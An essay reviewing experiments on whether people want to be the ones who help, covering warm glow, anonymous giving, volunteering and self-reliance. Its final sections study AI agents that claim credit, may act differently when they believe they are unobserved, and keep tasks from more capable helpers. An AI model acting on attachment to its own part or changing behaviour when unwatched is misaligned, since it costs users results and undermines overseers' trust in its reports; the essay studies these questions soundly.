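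Greaves and colleagues suspect that people who want to make a difference often want a meaningful life. A donor who protects children from malaria can look back on something she did, while one who funds a long shot will probably have nothing to look back on. They find this motive incoherent in a person who hopes to find meaning by being benevolent, since she would be giving up benevolence to get it. Their criticism does not apply to someone who openly wants both a good result and a part in bringing it about. In a talk on the paper, Greaves sums up its message as a warning to be careful about thinking in terms of making a difference. She and her colleagues do not tell people to stop trying to make one, and the abstract of the published version, Greaves et al. (2024), describes benevolence and difference-making as "not strictly mutually inconsistent."

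### Turning the example into a test

The boats could be the basis for an experiment in which the difference an agent makes and the final result favor different options. A coin toss decides whether another donor gives a charity $10 or nothing. The participant chooses between two gifts, both paid for by the researchers. One adds $10 either way, while the other adds nothing if the donor gives and $20 plus a bonus of x if the donor does not.

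The charity ends up with $10 or $20 if the participant chooses the certain gift, and $10 or $20 plus x if she chooses the other. A participant who cares only about the outcome should choose the second gift for any x above zero. She loses nothing either way, so she has no selfish reason to choose the first.

The test can also detect contribution concern in people who aren't risk averse. Suppose a participant values having added something herself as much as w extra dollars for the charity. The certain gift is worth 15 + w to her on average. The other gift is worth 15 + x/2 + w/2, because she has only an even chance of adding anything. She chooses the certain gift if w is greater than x. By raising x until she changes her mind, the researchers could learn how much she would let the charity lose in order to be sure of having contributed.

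Choosing the second gift would not prove that the participant cares about outcomes, since someone who wants to maximize her average difference would choose it too. Choosing the certain gift also has other possible explanations. The participant may have considered only her own gift and not the other donor's money, so the researchers should show her the charity's totals for each option. They should also ask some participants to choose between the same two gifts on behalf of a stranger. If people prefer the certain gift only when they are giving it themselves, they care about their part in the result. If they also prefer it when choosing for a stranger, they probably just dislike gambles that may achieve nothing.

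A different version could test for Jon's motive. Participants would choose between two arrangements for doing an hour's work for a charity. In one, the researchers give the charity $20 and the participant's work adds $3. In the other, they give $2 and her work adds $10. By the definition Greaves and colleagues use, she also makes the larger difference by choosing the first arrangement, because her choice brings in the $20. If she picks the second, the charity gets $11 less. She seems to be counting her difference only from when she starts work, though she might also find it dull to work for $3 an hour.

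### Williams on integrity

Philosophers have also defended giving special importance to one's own acts. The best-known defense comes from Bernard Williams. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, he wanted moral theory to avoid alienating people from their deepest values and life projects. In *A critique of utilitarianism* (1973), he argued that utilitarianism, which judges acts by the total welfare they produce, cannot make sense of integrity.

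His central case is a man who must decide whether to kill someone. If he refuses, somebody else will kill that person and several others. Counting lives favors killing, and Greaves and colleagues say most philosophers agree, although many think the man also has very strong reasons to refuse. If he refuses, a critic may accuse him of letting more people die to keep his own hands clean.

Williams argues in *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence* that this accusation is about a particular motive, and that choosing the option with the worse result is not enough to justify it. A person who dies bravely in a hopeless cause may be foolish, but he is not self-indulgent. The accusation fits someone who cares less about other people than about his own caring about them. A generous person thinks about what somebody needs and takes pleasure in how things will be once they have it, whereas a self-indulgent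 person thinks about his own generosity and takes pleasure in having expressed it.

Utilitarians can have this fault too. Williams describes a man who abandons someone who depends on him to promote the general welfare, because he likes to think of himself as a good utilitarian. A donor who wants above all to be someone who makes an enormous difference could be criticized for the same reason, even if her gifts do more good than anyone else's.

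Williams holds that people with integrity act on their deepest commitments and think about those commitments, so integrity itself is not a motive. The thought "not through me" is not a motive either, because a person who says it must have some further reason for refusing, such as horror at the act, fear of being tainted, or pride. Some of Falk's participants refused to have a mouse killed even when they expected it to die anyway. Their refusal doesn't show which reason they had, and if asked, they might say only "not through me."

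Williams also argues that nobody can have deep commitments and drop them whenever another choice would do more good overall. If we want people to be generous and affectionate, we must accept that they will sometimes choose what a utilitarian would call the wrong act. On this view, occasionally choosing a worse outcome is weak evidence of vanity.

This gives little support to someone who insists on being the one who helps, because Williams defends people who refuse to do something terrible, and helping is different. Greaves and colleagues quote the philosopher Liam Murphy's point that a rule against killing gives each person the aim of not killing anyone herself, while beneficence gives everyone the same aim, that people benefit as much as possible. Someone who jumps into the pond ahead of a better rescuer cannot say she was thinking only of what the child needed, but by Williams's own account,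 a generous person in her position would be thinking about the child.

His defense is more convincing when the person who needs help has a reason to care who provides it. A patient expecting an old friend will not be satisfied with a stranger who is equally good company, so a friend who insists on going herself may be thinking only of the patient. To measure concern for one's own contribution, researchers therefore need recipients who don't mind who helps them, and participants who know this.

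## When nobody will know who helped

A recipient may thank the helper even if they don't mind who helps. Helpers can also gain a good reputation or a favor in return, and some people may help for these rewards. Researchers remove these rewards by making the help anonymous, so that nobody else can trace it to the helper.

A helper who stays anonymous still knows that she helped. Suppose a volunteer stocks the food bank's shelves at night, and everyone assumes that the regular crew did it. She can't have come for thanks. But she may have wanted the families to have food, or she may enjoy having provided it, which is called warm glow. Both motives can be satisfied in secret. Anonymous help is therefore good evidence against a wish for credit from others, but it can't by itself separate concern for the outcome from warm glow.

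Researchers can learn more from anonymous help if it is also redundant. Tonin and Vlassopoulos seated participants at isolated desks and had them identify their decisions only by code number. Their gifts did not change the charity's total, so neither a wish for thanks nor concern for that total can explain why they gave. In most experiments on anonymity, the help does change the result, so they test only for credit-seeking.

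### Toddlers and a curtain

The pupil-dilation studies left open whether toddlers want recognition from the person they help, because that person was always there to give it. Hepach, Haberl and colleagues (2016) hid the helper from the recipient in *Toddlers Help Anonymously*. In their first experiment, 144 children aged 18 months learned to use a box with a handle on one side. An adult on the other side could drop a ball into the box but couldn't get it back unless the child lifted the handle. For half the children, the adult was tidying up, dropped the ball by accident and reached for it. For the other half, she threw the ball in on purpose, as her turn in a game.

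Some children faced a familiar adult who made eye contact, and others faced a stranger who ignored them. The rest could hear a stranger behind a curtain but see only her hand. The table shows the share of children who lifted the handle at least once in the first two of four trials.

| | Familiar adult, eye contact | Stranger, no eye contact | Stranger behind a curtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult needs the ball back | 42% | 38% | 38% |
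| Adult is playing a game | 71% | 58% | 38% |

The curtain made children less willing to play the game, so they had noticed it, but it made almost no difference to how often they helped. Each figure comes from only 24 children, and few of them helped in any condition. The experiment also had no group in which the adult neither needed the ball nor wanted to play, so some of the children counted as helping may just have enjoyed using the handle.

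A second experiment, with 48 children, dealt with that problem. An adult arranged objects on a table, such as toy animals in a fenced meadow. When a colleague called her away, she left the last object at the table's edge, and the colleague made it fall by pulling a hidden string. When the adult left the room, 75% of the children put the object back at least once in the first two trials. When she stayed but turned away, 63% did. A third group heard her say that she was not going to put the object there, and 25% of them put it back after she left. If the children had only liked tidying, the third group would have put the object back as often as the first.

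Hepach and colleagues call this *immediate* anonymity, because nobody is watching when the child helps. *Ultimate* anonymity would mean that nobody could ever find out. The children didn't have ultimate anonymity, because the colleague came in afterwards and could see the object back on the table. A parent also sat in the room, facing away. But an 18-month-old is unlikely to have helped in the hope that somebody would later work out who did it.

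The children may still have enjoyed helping. In earlier research, toddlers looked happier after giving a treat to a puppet, but an adult had prompted them, so they may have enjoyed following instructions. *Toddlers Are Happier Giving to Others Than to Themselves* (2026) describes a test of this explanation with 134 children aged about 17 to 24 months, who also had to give a treat to themselves. They were happier giving to others. A child who puts a toy sheep back on the table while an adult is away may therefore do it because they want the adult to have it there, or because putting it back feels good.

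### Coins in a padded envelope

Economists study anonymous giving with the *dictator game*, in which one person divides a sum of money and another has to accept the division. *Giving in Dictator Games* (Koch and Normann, 2006) summarizes two earlier experiments. In one, 70% of participants gave something, and recipients got 24% of the money on average. In the other, where even the experimenters could not tell who had given what, only 36% gave something, and the average gift was 9.2% of the money.

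Koch and Normann tested whether the remaining givers were worried about what recipients would think. A recipient who knows the rules can feel cheated even by a stranger she can't identify, and a participant may want to avoid that. Koch and Normann mailed the money to people picked at random from British phone directories. Half also received the instructions for the experiment. The rest received only the money, so they didn't know that anyone had decided how much to send them.

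The researchers designed the procedure to keep the gifts secret. Each participant received ten £1 coins and ten metal discs of the same size and weight. She put any ten pieces in a padded return envelope and kept the other ten, so the envelope looked the same however much money she gave. Two of the 14 envelopes in each session started with only discs, so nobody could be sure that a person who returned ten discs had been selfish. A randomly chosen participant checked the procedure and helped to post the letters.

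When recipients knew about the experiment, 15 of 36 participants gave something, and the average gift was 10.3% of the money. When recipients knew nothing about it, 13 of 36 gave, and the average was 9.4%. Koch and Normann conclude that the givers had internal reasons. They list concern for the recipient, warm glow, a wish to think well of oneself and avoidance of guilt, which their experiment can't separate. With only 36 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect of what recipients knew.

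Other researchers disagree about how much people give when nobody can see their choices. Barmettler, Fehr and Zehnder (2011), in *Big Experimenter Is Watching You! Anonymity and Prosocial Behavior in the Laboratory*, hid participants' choices from the experimenters in three common games and found no significant effect. Franzen and Pointner (2012), in *Anonymity in the dictator game revisited*, used *randomized response*, a technique in which chance determines some people's answers so that nobody can tell whether a given answer was sincere. In two experiments with a total of 290 people, this reduced giving from its level under the usual secrecy to negligible amounts. Participants may have given more under the usual secrecy because they didn't fully trust it. Alternatively, randomized response may reduce both people's concern for what others think and their sense of responsibility for their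 choices, because chance plays a part in the result.

An audience may also have more effect on how much people give than on whether they give. In *It's not you (well, it is a bit you), it's me*, Grossman and Levy (2024) made some of their 960 online participants feel watched. These participants were no more likely to give, but their average gift was larger. Grossman and Levy suggest that charities seeking new donors should appeal to people's self-image.

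### Helping to learn that one is good

According to theories of *self-signaling*, people help partly to learn that they are good. This seems to require a person who both knows and doesn't know how kind she is. Van der Weele and von Siemens (2014) explain in *Bracelets of Pride and Guilt?* that this is possible, according to the theory, because people remember their actions more easily than their feelings. A donor may forget a moment of compassion but remember making a large gift, and infer that she is generous. Economists model this as a game between the person who acts and her later self, who judges her by what she did.

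Self-signaling is one possible source of warm glow. Unlike concern for one's own contribution, it can be satisfied by the decision to give, even if the money never arrives.

The economist Zachary Grossman (not Crumpler's co-author) used this feature to separate self-signaling from signaling to others. Participants in his dictator game chose between a generous and a selfish division, and their choice took effect either for certain or with a one-in-three chance. As with duty in Chen and Schonger's experiments, a lower chance of taking effect reduces the expected cost of a generous choice but not its value as proof of generosity, so self-signaling predicts more generosity when the chance is lower.

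If a participant wants to impress the recipient, her response to the odds may depend on what the recipient will learn. If the recipient will learn the odds and the result but not the choice, she can keep the money and have the recipient blame bad luck, so she may give less at long odds. If the recipient will learn only the result, the odds don't affect how she looks to anyone else, and self-signaling is the better explanation for any increase in giving.

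Van der Weele and von Siemens, who describe an earlier draft of the study, report that donations did not rise at lower odds, although self-signaling predicts that they would. This may be because participants could only give the money or keep it. Some who would have kept it could give instead, but those who would have given it could not give more. They could only switch to keeping it, perhaps by telling themselves that the gift would probably have failed anyway. In Chen and Schonger's experiments, where participants chose an amount, gifts grew as the odds fell, which fits both self-signaling and duty.

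Van der Weele and von Siemens tried a more direct approach by making the decision harder to forget. They attached cloth bracelets to the wrists of 122 students in Frankfurt, who then divided €20 between themselves and the Red Cross's work in Syria. All the students could earn another €10 by coming back. The only difference was that some knew the researchers would cut off their bracelets at the end of the session, while others knew they would have to wear theirs for two weeks to earn the €10, as a private reminder of the experiment.

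Students who would keep the bracelet expected to remember the experiment more often, and later reported that they had. But they gave an average of €6.86, compared with €7.09 in the other group. The sample was large enough to make a medium-sized effect unlikely, but it could have missed a small one. A student may also care only about how she feels when she leaves the room, and a two-week reminder would not strengthen that motive.

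### When the helper never finds out

A stricter test would also keep the helpers from learning whose act had worked. Nobody seems to have run one. In one possible version, five people can each pay $1 to pack a food parcel. A machine picks one parcel at random and sends it to a family, and the food in the others goes back to the store. A participant learns that the other four have already packed theirs, so the family will get a parcel whatever she does. Afterwards, the researchers tell some participants whether the machine picked their parcel and destroy the record for others.

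Let q be the chance that the machine picks her parcel, w the value to her of having fed the family, k the value of knowing that she did, and s the value of having acted generously. Packing a parcel is worth

- q(w + k) + s if she will find out,
- qw + s if she never will.

Secrecy removes k, and the number of parcels changes q. The table shows when a participant with only one motive would pay, assuming that w and k are each worth $8 and s is worth $1.60.

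| What she wants | 5 parcels, will find out | 5 parcels, never finds out | 20 parcels, never finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the family has food | No | No | No |
| To know that she fed them | Yes | No | No |
| To have fed them, even without knowing | Yes | Yes | No |
| To have acted generously | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Contribution concern in the strict sense is the wish in the third row. A participant with this wish pays when she has a fair chance of being the one who fed the family, even though she will never know if she was, and stops when the chance becomes too small. Other motives could produce the same choices. A participant who feels obliged to pack a parcel would behave like one who wants to have acted generously. Some people might also pay to take part in any draw, as they do in a raffle, and researchers could check for this by running the same draw with no family to feed.

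### Credit and blame between AI agents

In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) studied how AI agents divide credit when they work together, comparing 800 agents with 764 people. All the agents ran on the same language model, Llama-3.3-70B, with prompts that made some cautious and others bold.

Participants worked in pairs to gather food near a predator. Each picked a position from 1 to 9, and the pair went to the midpoint. Higher positions offered more food but a greater risk of capture, and the partners shared gains and losses equally. After each round, each partner stated its own share of the responsibility. The researchers called this credit if the pair had found food and blame if the predator had caught them.

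On average, people claimed 8 percentage points more of the credit than of the blame. For agents the gap was 3 points, and they split responsibility evenly in 74% of their answers. The gap among people came mainly from the more cautious partner, who claimed 47% of the credit but accepted only 30% of the blame. Among agents it came mainly from the bolder partner, which claimed 66% of the credit and accepted 57% of the blame.

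These answers are weak evidence of what the agents wanted. The agents gained nothing by claiming credit, and they did it because the researchers asked for a number. Language models learn from text in which people take credit for successes and play down their part in failures, so an agent could reproduce the habit without wanting credit. The even splits don't show that the agents were modest either, since the middle of a scale is an easy default. Even if the agents did want credit, that would be different from being concerned about their own contribution.

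The agents' answers were also only weakly related to how they behaved toward each other. People who gave more weight to their partner's preferences when choosing a position also showed a smaller gap between credit and blame (a correlation of −0.25). Among agents the correlation was −0.15, and it nearly disappeared once the researchers accounted for how far apart the partners' choices were. Okada and colleagues therefore warn against relying on agents' reports to oversee them. They tested only one model, and others may behave differently.

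A better test would measure how much agents will give up for credit. After a successful round, an agent could give up some of the shared food to have the record name it as the one responsible. Some agents should have the chance to give up food to have their partner named, which would help show whether they simply want the record to be complete.

### Telling a model that nobody is watching

Researchers could also compare what an agent does with and without an audience, but it is hard to convince a model that it has no audience. The model has only a written assurance, as it does for the odds in a version of the Zurich experiment, and that assurance usually comes from the people who will read its reply. The model may therefore treat the situation as a test, as it may in scenarios about its own replacement.

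If an agent helps just as much after reading that nobody will see its work, it may not care about an audience, or it may not believe the message. A drop in helping is more informative, because the agent must have responded to something in the message. But it may have taken "nobody will see this" to mean the work was unimportant.

Researchers can avoid the problem by varying credit without promising secrecy. Suppose an agent working on shared software finds a small bug outside its assignment. In half of the trials, the system records any repair under the agent's name, and in the other half, under an account that many agents share. The agent may suspect in both cases that someone is watching, so suspicion alone would not explain a difference in how many bugs it repairs. If it repairs fewer when the shared account is used, it may want credit. But it may also be reluctant to change other people's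 code when nobody would know whom to ask about the change, so the researchers should include bugs that it has explicit permission to fix.

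## Whether people give way to a more effective helper

In most of the experiments so far, people could have a part in a good result without making it worse, but that may not be possible when a more effective helper could take over. Suppose the food bank has one packing table, where a volunteer packs 20 boxes an hour, and a newcomer who packs 30 offers to replace her. If she stays, the families get ten fewer boxes an hour. A researcher who varied the newcomer's speed could find out how many boxes she would let the families lose before she stepped aside. If she cares only about the families and knows how fast each of them works, she will step aside for anyone faster. But she might also stay because she wrongly thinks the newcomer is slower, so the researcher has to find out what she believes before concluding that she cares about her own contribution.

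### Giving time when money would do more

Many donors make a similar choice when they volunteer. Brown, Meer and Williams (2013), in *Why Do People Volunteer?*, give the example of a consultant who earns $100 an hour and spends an hour working in a soup kitchen. The kitchen would do better if she worked an extra hour at her job and donated the pay. Yet high earners volunteer about as often as other people. In a 2011 American survey, 5.2% of full-time workers in the top quarter of earnings had volunteered on the day they described, compared with 4.9% in the bottom quarter. The volunteers in both groups spent a little over two hours on it.

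The consultant would contribute to the kitchen's work whether she gave money or volunteered. If she prefers to volunteer, she may specifically want to do the work herself.

Lilley and Slonim (2013), in *The Price of Warm Glow*, measured how much people sacrifice for preferences like hers. They compare the income a donor gave up, C, with the least she could have given up while providing the charity with the same amount, C*. The price of warm glow, which they also call the price of impurity, is the wasted share of her sacrifice:

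(C − C*) / C

For example, a student has $15 and 40 minutes to work. She can fill one envelope a minute, either for a firm that pays her 30 cents an envelope or unpaid for a charity that would otherwise pay someone else the same rate. The researchers add 50% to any money she donates to the charity. She gives $5 and volunteers for 30 minutes.

| | Her choice | Cheapest way to give the same amount |
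|---|---|---|
| Money donated | $5 | $11 |
| Minutes volunteered | 30 | 0 |
| Value to the charity | $16.50 | $16.50 |
| Income she keeps | $13 | $16 |
| Income she gives up | $14 | $11 |

Her price of warm glow is (14 − 11)/14, or about 0.21. From the charity's point of view, she wasted about 21 cents of every dollar she gave up. If she had donated the whole $14 as money, the charity would have received $21.

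Lilley and Slonim gave 100 students in Sydney 24 choices like this one, with different wages, taxes, starting amounts and matching rates, and carried out one at random. Students did the same work whether it was for the charity, which ran small schools in Uganda, or for the firm, an optometrist's. Giving money did more for the charity in two-thirds of the choices, and giving time did more in the rest. The students first practiced on exercises that showed how the same sacrifice could produce different amounts for the charity, and 92 of them finished these without help.

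Each student's screen also showed a certificate that she would receive at the end. For half of the students, it showed the total value of their gifts to the charity, and for the rest, how much money and time they had given. Everyone could see the charity's total elsewhere on the screen, so the certificates differed only in what they emphasized.

The average price of warm glow was 0.21 among students whose certificates emphasized their sacrifice and 0.16 among those whose certificates emphasized the charity's total. Every student who gave anything chose the less effective way at least once. But the students in the sacrifice group also gave more, with gifts worth an average of $17.36 to the charity, compared with $15.53 in the other group. Emphasizing the charity's total therefore made giving more efficient but left the charity with about 10% less. Lilley and Slonim suggest this is one reason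 charities don't tell volunteers how little their time is worth.

The price of warm glow measures more than a wish to do the work oneself, because students also wasted money by giving cash instead of volunteering. When the firm paid only 10 cents per envelope, an hour of volunteering cost them little and did more good than a cash gift of the same cost. Many gave cash anyway, and the average price was 0.215, higher than at either of the other wages. Lilley and Slonim attribute this to donors liking to give some of both, because each kind of gift brings its own warm glow, which fades as the gift grows. Some students may also have missed the better option. The price was lower among those studying economics or business, and Lilley and Slonim acknowledge that these students may have been more attentive or found the calculation easier.

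### The same work, for oneself or for charity

Brown and colleagues tested a simpler choice. Students at Texas A&M University spent up to 75 minutes moving sliders on a screen to target positions, for a few cents per slider. In the main version, they could switch at any time between earning for themselves and earning for a charity they had chosen, and at the end they could also donate some of their own earnings. Each student then watched in private as the experimenter put the charity's share in an envelope as cash, whether the student had earned it for the charity directly or donated it at the end.

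When each slider earned 3 cents for either the student or the charity, about three-quarters of donations came from working directly for the charity. When a slider earned 4 cents for the student but only 3 for the charity, students could have given more by working for themselves and donating their pay. Slightly over half of donations still came from direct work, which raised a quarter less per slider.

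Some students could only work for the charity, and others could only donate their pay. In the first group, 72% gave something, and gifts across the whole group averaged 20% of what they earned. In the second group, 31% gave something, and the average was 5%.

These students were alone at their screens and moved the same sliders whoever got the money. Three common reasons for volunteering therefore can't explain the difference:

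- enjoying the task,
- learning a skill,
- meeting people.

Outside the laboratory, all three may matter a great deal. The consultant may enjoy serving soup as a break from office work, and Brown and colleagues note that volunteers may also see grateful faces and make useful contacts.

Students had more opportunities to give time than money. Letting people donate money throughout the task increased small gifts, but most of the gap between giving time and giving money remained. Students also didn't seem to start working for the charity and forget to stop, since the typical student who gave time switched back and forth three times.

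*Loss aversion*, the tendency to mind losing money more than failing to gain it, is harder to rule out. A student who donates her pay gives up money she already has, while one who works for the charity never receives it. Brown and colleagues point out that Lilley and Slonim's students preferred to give time even though they committed themselves before doing the work. But those students had already received $15 or $25 that they could donate, so giving money could still have felt like a loss.

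### Betting on oneself

Economists have also studied how much people pay to keep a task or decision that someone else could handle better. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) paired each student in a University of Delaware experiment with a partner who would take a different quiz. For each $20 prize, the student chose whether to bet on herself answering one of her own questions correctly or on her partner answering one of his.

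People tend to be overconfident, so a student might bet on herself because she wrongly expects to do better. Owens and colleagues therefore collected her estimates before telling her about the bets. She saw each question for 15 seconds and estimated the chance that she, or her partner, would get it right. She could win money for accurate estimates. When she later chose between two questions, she saw only her own two estimates.

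Owens and colleagues (2014) report that students bet on themselves 64.9% of the time. If the students had followed their estimates, they would have done so 56.4% of the time. The gap is smaller in the working paper than in the published paper (59.9% against 56.3%). The average student was willing to give up 8–15% of her expected winnings from the bets to rely on herself.

The working paper also shows that this preference depends on its cost. When a student's two estimates differed by more than 20 percentage points, she nearly always bet on the person she rated higher. When the estimates were within ten points of each other, students bet on themselves 65.8% of the time, compared with the 53.8% their estimates would have predicted. Most students acted as if they had a *switch point*, which is how much higher the partner's success rate had to be before they would bet on him. By their own estimates,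 it averaged between 3 and 6 percentage points, depending on how the researchers calculated it. But students differed widely. On the stricter calculation, 18 of 69 gave up money to rely on themselves, 6 gave up money to rely on their partners, and the rest did neither.

A student also knows her own abilities better than her partner's, and may dislike betting on someone she knows little about. To test this, Owens and colleagues told some students how confident the partner was. Others also learned his score on an earlier quiz and how many previous students had answered the question correctly. The evidence is mixed. In the best-informed group, the total number of bets on oneself was almost exactly what the estimates predicted, but the average switch point did not fall. A few students in that group often bet on their partners at a cost, which offset the other students' preference for betting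 on themselves.

Asking for estimates could also have hidden some of the effect. A student who likes relying on herself may overstate her chances, which makes her later bets look like overconfidence. Students who saw both numbers on the screen may have been embarrassed to choose the lower one. In a separate group that saw the actual questions and never gave estimates, students bet on themselves 64.9% of the time.

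### The value of deciding

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, avoided the problem of beliefs by making the odds explicit. Participants could keep a decision about a risky project or let a partner make it. Whoever decided also chose how much effort to put in, which set the project's chance of success. Each participant stated the least effort she would require from her partner before handing over the decision. At that level of effort, she was indifferent between keeping the decision and giving it up. The researchers then presented both options as lotteries, with the same chances and payoffs but no decision to make, and measured how much each lottery was worth to her.

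Suppose a participant would get a lottery she values at $10 by keeping the decision, and she hands the decision over only if her partner's effort gives her a lottery she values at $12 or more. She is willing to give up $2 to decide for herself. Bartling and colleagues found that the large majority of participants placed some value on deciding itself.

People might want to make decisions themselves because they like power, dislike depending on others, or like relying on themselves. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (Ferreira and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments in France and Japan that separated these motives. Self-reliance was the only one with a significant effect in either country. It resembles concern for one's own contribution, since a self-reliant person wants the result to come from her own effort or judgment.

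A person may accept a more effective helper if she can still contribute a little. *Don't patronize me!*, an article on "preferences for authorship", cites experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people were unwilling to use algorithms that predicted outcomes far better than they could, unless they could have a small effect on the prediction. They may have wanted a part in the result, or they may have hoped to catch an occasional large error.

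Other people are eager to hand decisions over. In *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions*, Freer, Friedman and Weidenholzer (2026) let about 800 online investors choose among lotteries themselves or leave the choice to a previous investor. A surprisingly large share delegated even trivial choices. The researchers think these investors may have wanted to shift the blame if things went badly. Giving way therefore does not always show concern for the outcome, especially when the helper is no better.

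### When someone else bears the cost

In the quiz and the decision-rights experiments, people were deciding about their own payoffs. A student who bets on herself against the odds wastes only her own money. If a charity would lose the money instead, she might step aside sooner, or she might hold on longer because she wants to be the one who helps.

The economists Butera and Houser came closer to this situation in an experiment with real donations. Some donors could let an algorithm choose who received their money, which guaranteed an efficient recipient but gave them less control. This option did not lead people to give less. Donors who had more control reported more warm glow, but control played only a small role in how much people gave.

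This is some evidence that donors will give way to a better judge. But they still gave their own money and decided how much to give, so they kept a large part in the result. Some may also have gotten less enjoyment from giving but thought each dollar did more good, and the two effects may have canceled out.

Other donors respond more to control. Kessler, Milkman and Zhang, who study giving by rich and powerful people, contrast Butera and Houser's result with evidence that donors make significantly larger gifts when they can direct them to a specific college. A donor may direct her gift because she wants a larger role, or because she has a favorite college or knows which one needs the money most.

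Some people value deciding what others get even when they don't benefit from it. In *Preferences for power* (Pikulina and Tergiman, 2020), a substantial fraction of participants accepted lower payoffs for the power to determine someone else's payoff. They valued this power more when they determined the outcome directly. The researchers ruled out concern for the other person's payoff as the explanation, so these participants wanted influence whether or not it did any good. A donor who insists on choosing the recipient could have the same motive, and a researcher who sees only her insistence could mistake it for a wish to contribute to something good.

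Rewards from recipients give people another reason to act personally. *Doing well by doing good - or doing better by delegating?* reports an experiment in which an investor could send money to another participant or let a second investor decide about the transfer. Recipients could then reward both investors, and they gave more to the one who had made the decision. Delegating paid off for the first investor only if the second one's transfer was worth much more. Someone who wanted the reward would therefore reject a slightly better helper, as would someone who cared about their own contribution. A version with anonymous givers would distinguish the two motives.

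### Distrust of the go-between

A helper who looks more effective may also be less reliable. Someone who donates money instead of time has to trust the charity to spend it well, while a volunteer at a soup kitchen can see people getting food. Chlaß, Gangadharan and Jones (2015), in *Charitable giving and intermediation*, compared direct gifts with gifts through an intermediary that could keep some of the money without the donor seeing how much. The intermediary led 41% of donors to give less, while the rest gave as much or more.

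The donors who gave less may have cared only about the outcome and expected the intermediary to take too much. Those who gave as much may have trusted it, but some may have given extra to make up for what they expected it to keep, and others may have cared more about giving than about what arrived. Researchers can reduce distrust by guaranteeing what the better helper will deliver and letting the donor confirm the delivery. Lilley and Slonim promised to mail the donations as a single check and told students how to verify the payment.

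People may also keep a task to build their skill because they care about the outcome. The volunteer at the packing table may think that with a month's practice she will pack 35 boxes an hour. If so, the families get fewer boxes now if she keeps the table, but could get more later. A researcher could remove this reason by offering her the choice on her last day, when practice is no longer useful.

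### A quiz for charity

Owens and colleagues' quiz could test contribution concern more directly if the $20 went to a charity. Everyone in their experiment answered the questions regardless of how they bet, so the bet decided only whose answer counted. A student who bet on her partner lost no practice and saved no effort. A charity version would keep this advantage, and the researchers would pay the charity themselves, so she would not have to trust anyone else to pass the money on. If she thought she had a 50% chance of answering correctly and her partner had a 60% chance, betting on herself would cost the charity an average of $2.

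The researchers should also have the participant make the same bets for her own money, since people who like to rely on themselves may do so whatever is at stake. If she gave up more in expected winnings to bet on herself when the charity would benefit, that would suggest she wanted a part in helping it. But she might also be more careless with the charity's money than with her own. To check, the researchers could have her bet for the charity on one of two strangers, using their stated chances of success. If she chose between the strangers as carefully as she bet her own money, but still insisted on her own answers when she was one of the two, carelessness would not explain her choice.

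## Separating justified self-trust from attachment to one's own part

An AI agent that keeps a task instead of giving it to a helper may overrate itself or want to be the one who does it, like the students who bet on themselves in Owens and colleagues' quiz. It may also be right to keep the task, because a helper with a better overall record can still be worse at this one. Keeping the task shows the agent's concern for its own contribution only if it wants to be the one who does it.

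### The switch point

Suppose an agent has a chance p_self of completing a task successfully, and a helper has a chance p_helper. Success is worth V, and handing the task over costs c, for instance in fees or in time spent explaining the work. An agent that cares only about the result and judges both chances correctly hands the task over when

V × (p_helper − p_self) ≥ c

An agent may hold on for longer because it misjudges the gap between the two chances in its own favor by an amount b. It then sees a gap of only p_helper − p_self − b. It may also be attached to the task, and give it up only if the chance of success rises by a further k. Dividing the cost by V puts everything on the same scale, and the agent hands over when

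p_helper − p_self ≥ c/V + b + k

The right-hand side is the agent's switch point. Suppose a researcher gradually improves the helper and finds that the agent starts handing over tasks when the helper's success rate is 18 percentage points above its own. If the cost of a handoff is worth 3 points and the agent overrates itself relative to the helper by 10, then

k = 0.18 − 0.03 − 0.10 = 0.05

This agent would accept one more failure in every twenty tasks to keep the work for itself, which puts its attachment at 0.05. A researcher who overlooked its mistaken beliefs would have estimated 0.15, three times too high.

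Since k is what remains after subtracting the other terms, it also includes any motive the researcher forgot. For example, an agent may keep a task because it took the user's request as an instruction to do the work personally, which is closer to duty than to attachment. Researchers should therefore tell the agent that it may hand the task over.

Varying the stakes can help separate the terms. If keeping the task is worth a fixed amount K to the agent, then k is K/V, and the switch point is b + (c + K)/V. In the example, doubling V lowers the switch point from 0.18 to 0.14, and multiplying V by ten lowers it to about 0.11. At very high stakes the switch point is close to b, so a researcher can estimate the agent's misjudgment without asking about it. This works only if attachment doesn't grow with the stakes. It might, because an agent could care more about being the one who cures a disease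 than about being the one who fixes a typo.

A second variation helps identify the kind of attachment. An agent with contribution concern in the strict sense gets nothing extra from a failed attempt. If having a part in a success is worth w to it, k equals p_self × w/V, so the agent should be most attached to tasks it usually gets right. An agent that simply likes doing the work should be equally attached to tasks it often fails.

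### Measuring costs and beliefs

Researchers can measure p_self and p_helper by having the agent and the helper attempt the same tasks many times. To measure c/V, they can assign a task to one outside helper and let the agent move it to another at the usual cost. The agent has no part of its own to protect in that choice, so how much better the second helper must be before the agent moves the task depends only on that cost, provided the agent judges both helpers with equal accuracy.

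The agent's misjudgment, b, is harder to measure. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had AI agents attempt 100 difficult programming tasks and then asked other agents built on the same models how likely each solution was to be correct. All three models were far too optimistic:

| Model | Average estimate of success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
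| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Because b concerns the gap between the agent and the helper, these errors of 34 to 55 points don't estimate it. An agent that overrates itself and the helper equally still ranks them correctly. When Kaddour and colleagues compared models' ratings of different models' work, GPT rated its own solutions 23 points higher than those from another family, while Gemini rated GPT's solutions 19 points higher than its own. Some of GPT's preference for its own work may have been warranted, since it solved more of the tasks than the other models. A researcher therefore needs the agent's estimates of its own and the helper's success rates, along with the actual rates.

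The estimates also depend on how and when the researcher asks. Telling agents to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced their overconfidence by up to 15 points. Agents that saw only the task tended to tell successes from failures slightly better than agents that had read the finished solution, although the difference was within the margin of error. To explain a handoff decision, a researcher needs to know what the agent believed when it made the decision.

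The researcher can then check whether the agent's choices follow from those beliefs. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) applies this approach to a related choice, whether to attempt a task when failure is costly. The models were overconfident, but they predicted better than chance which tasks they could do. If an agent keeps a task even though it says the helper would do better and handing it over carries no penalty, a mistaken belief can't be the reason.

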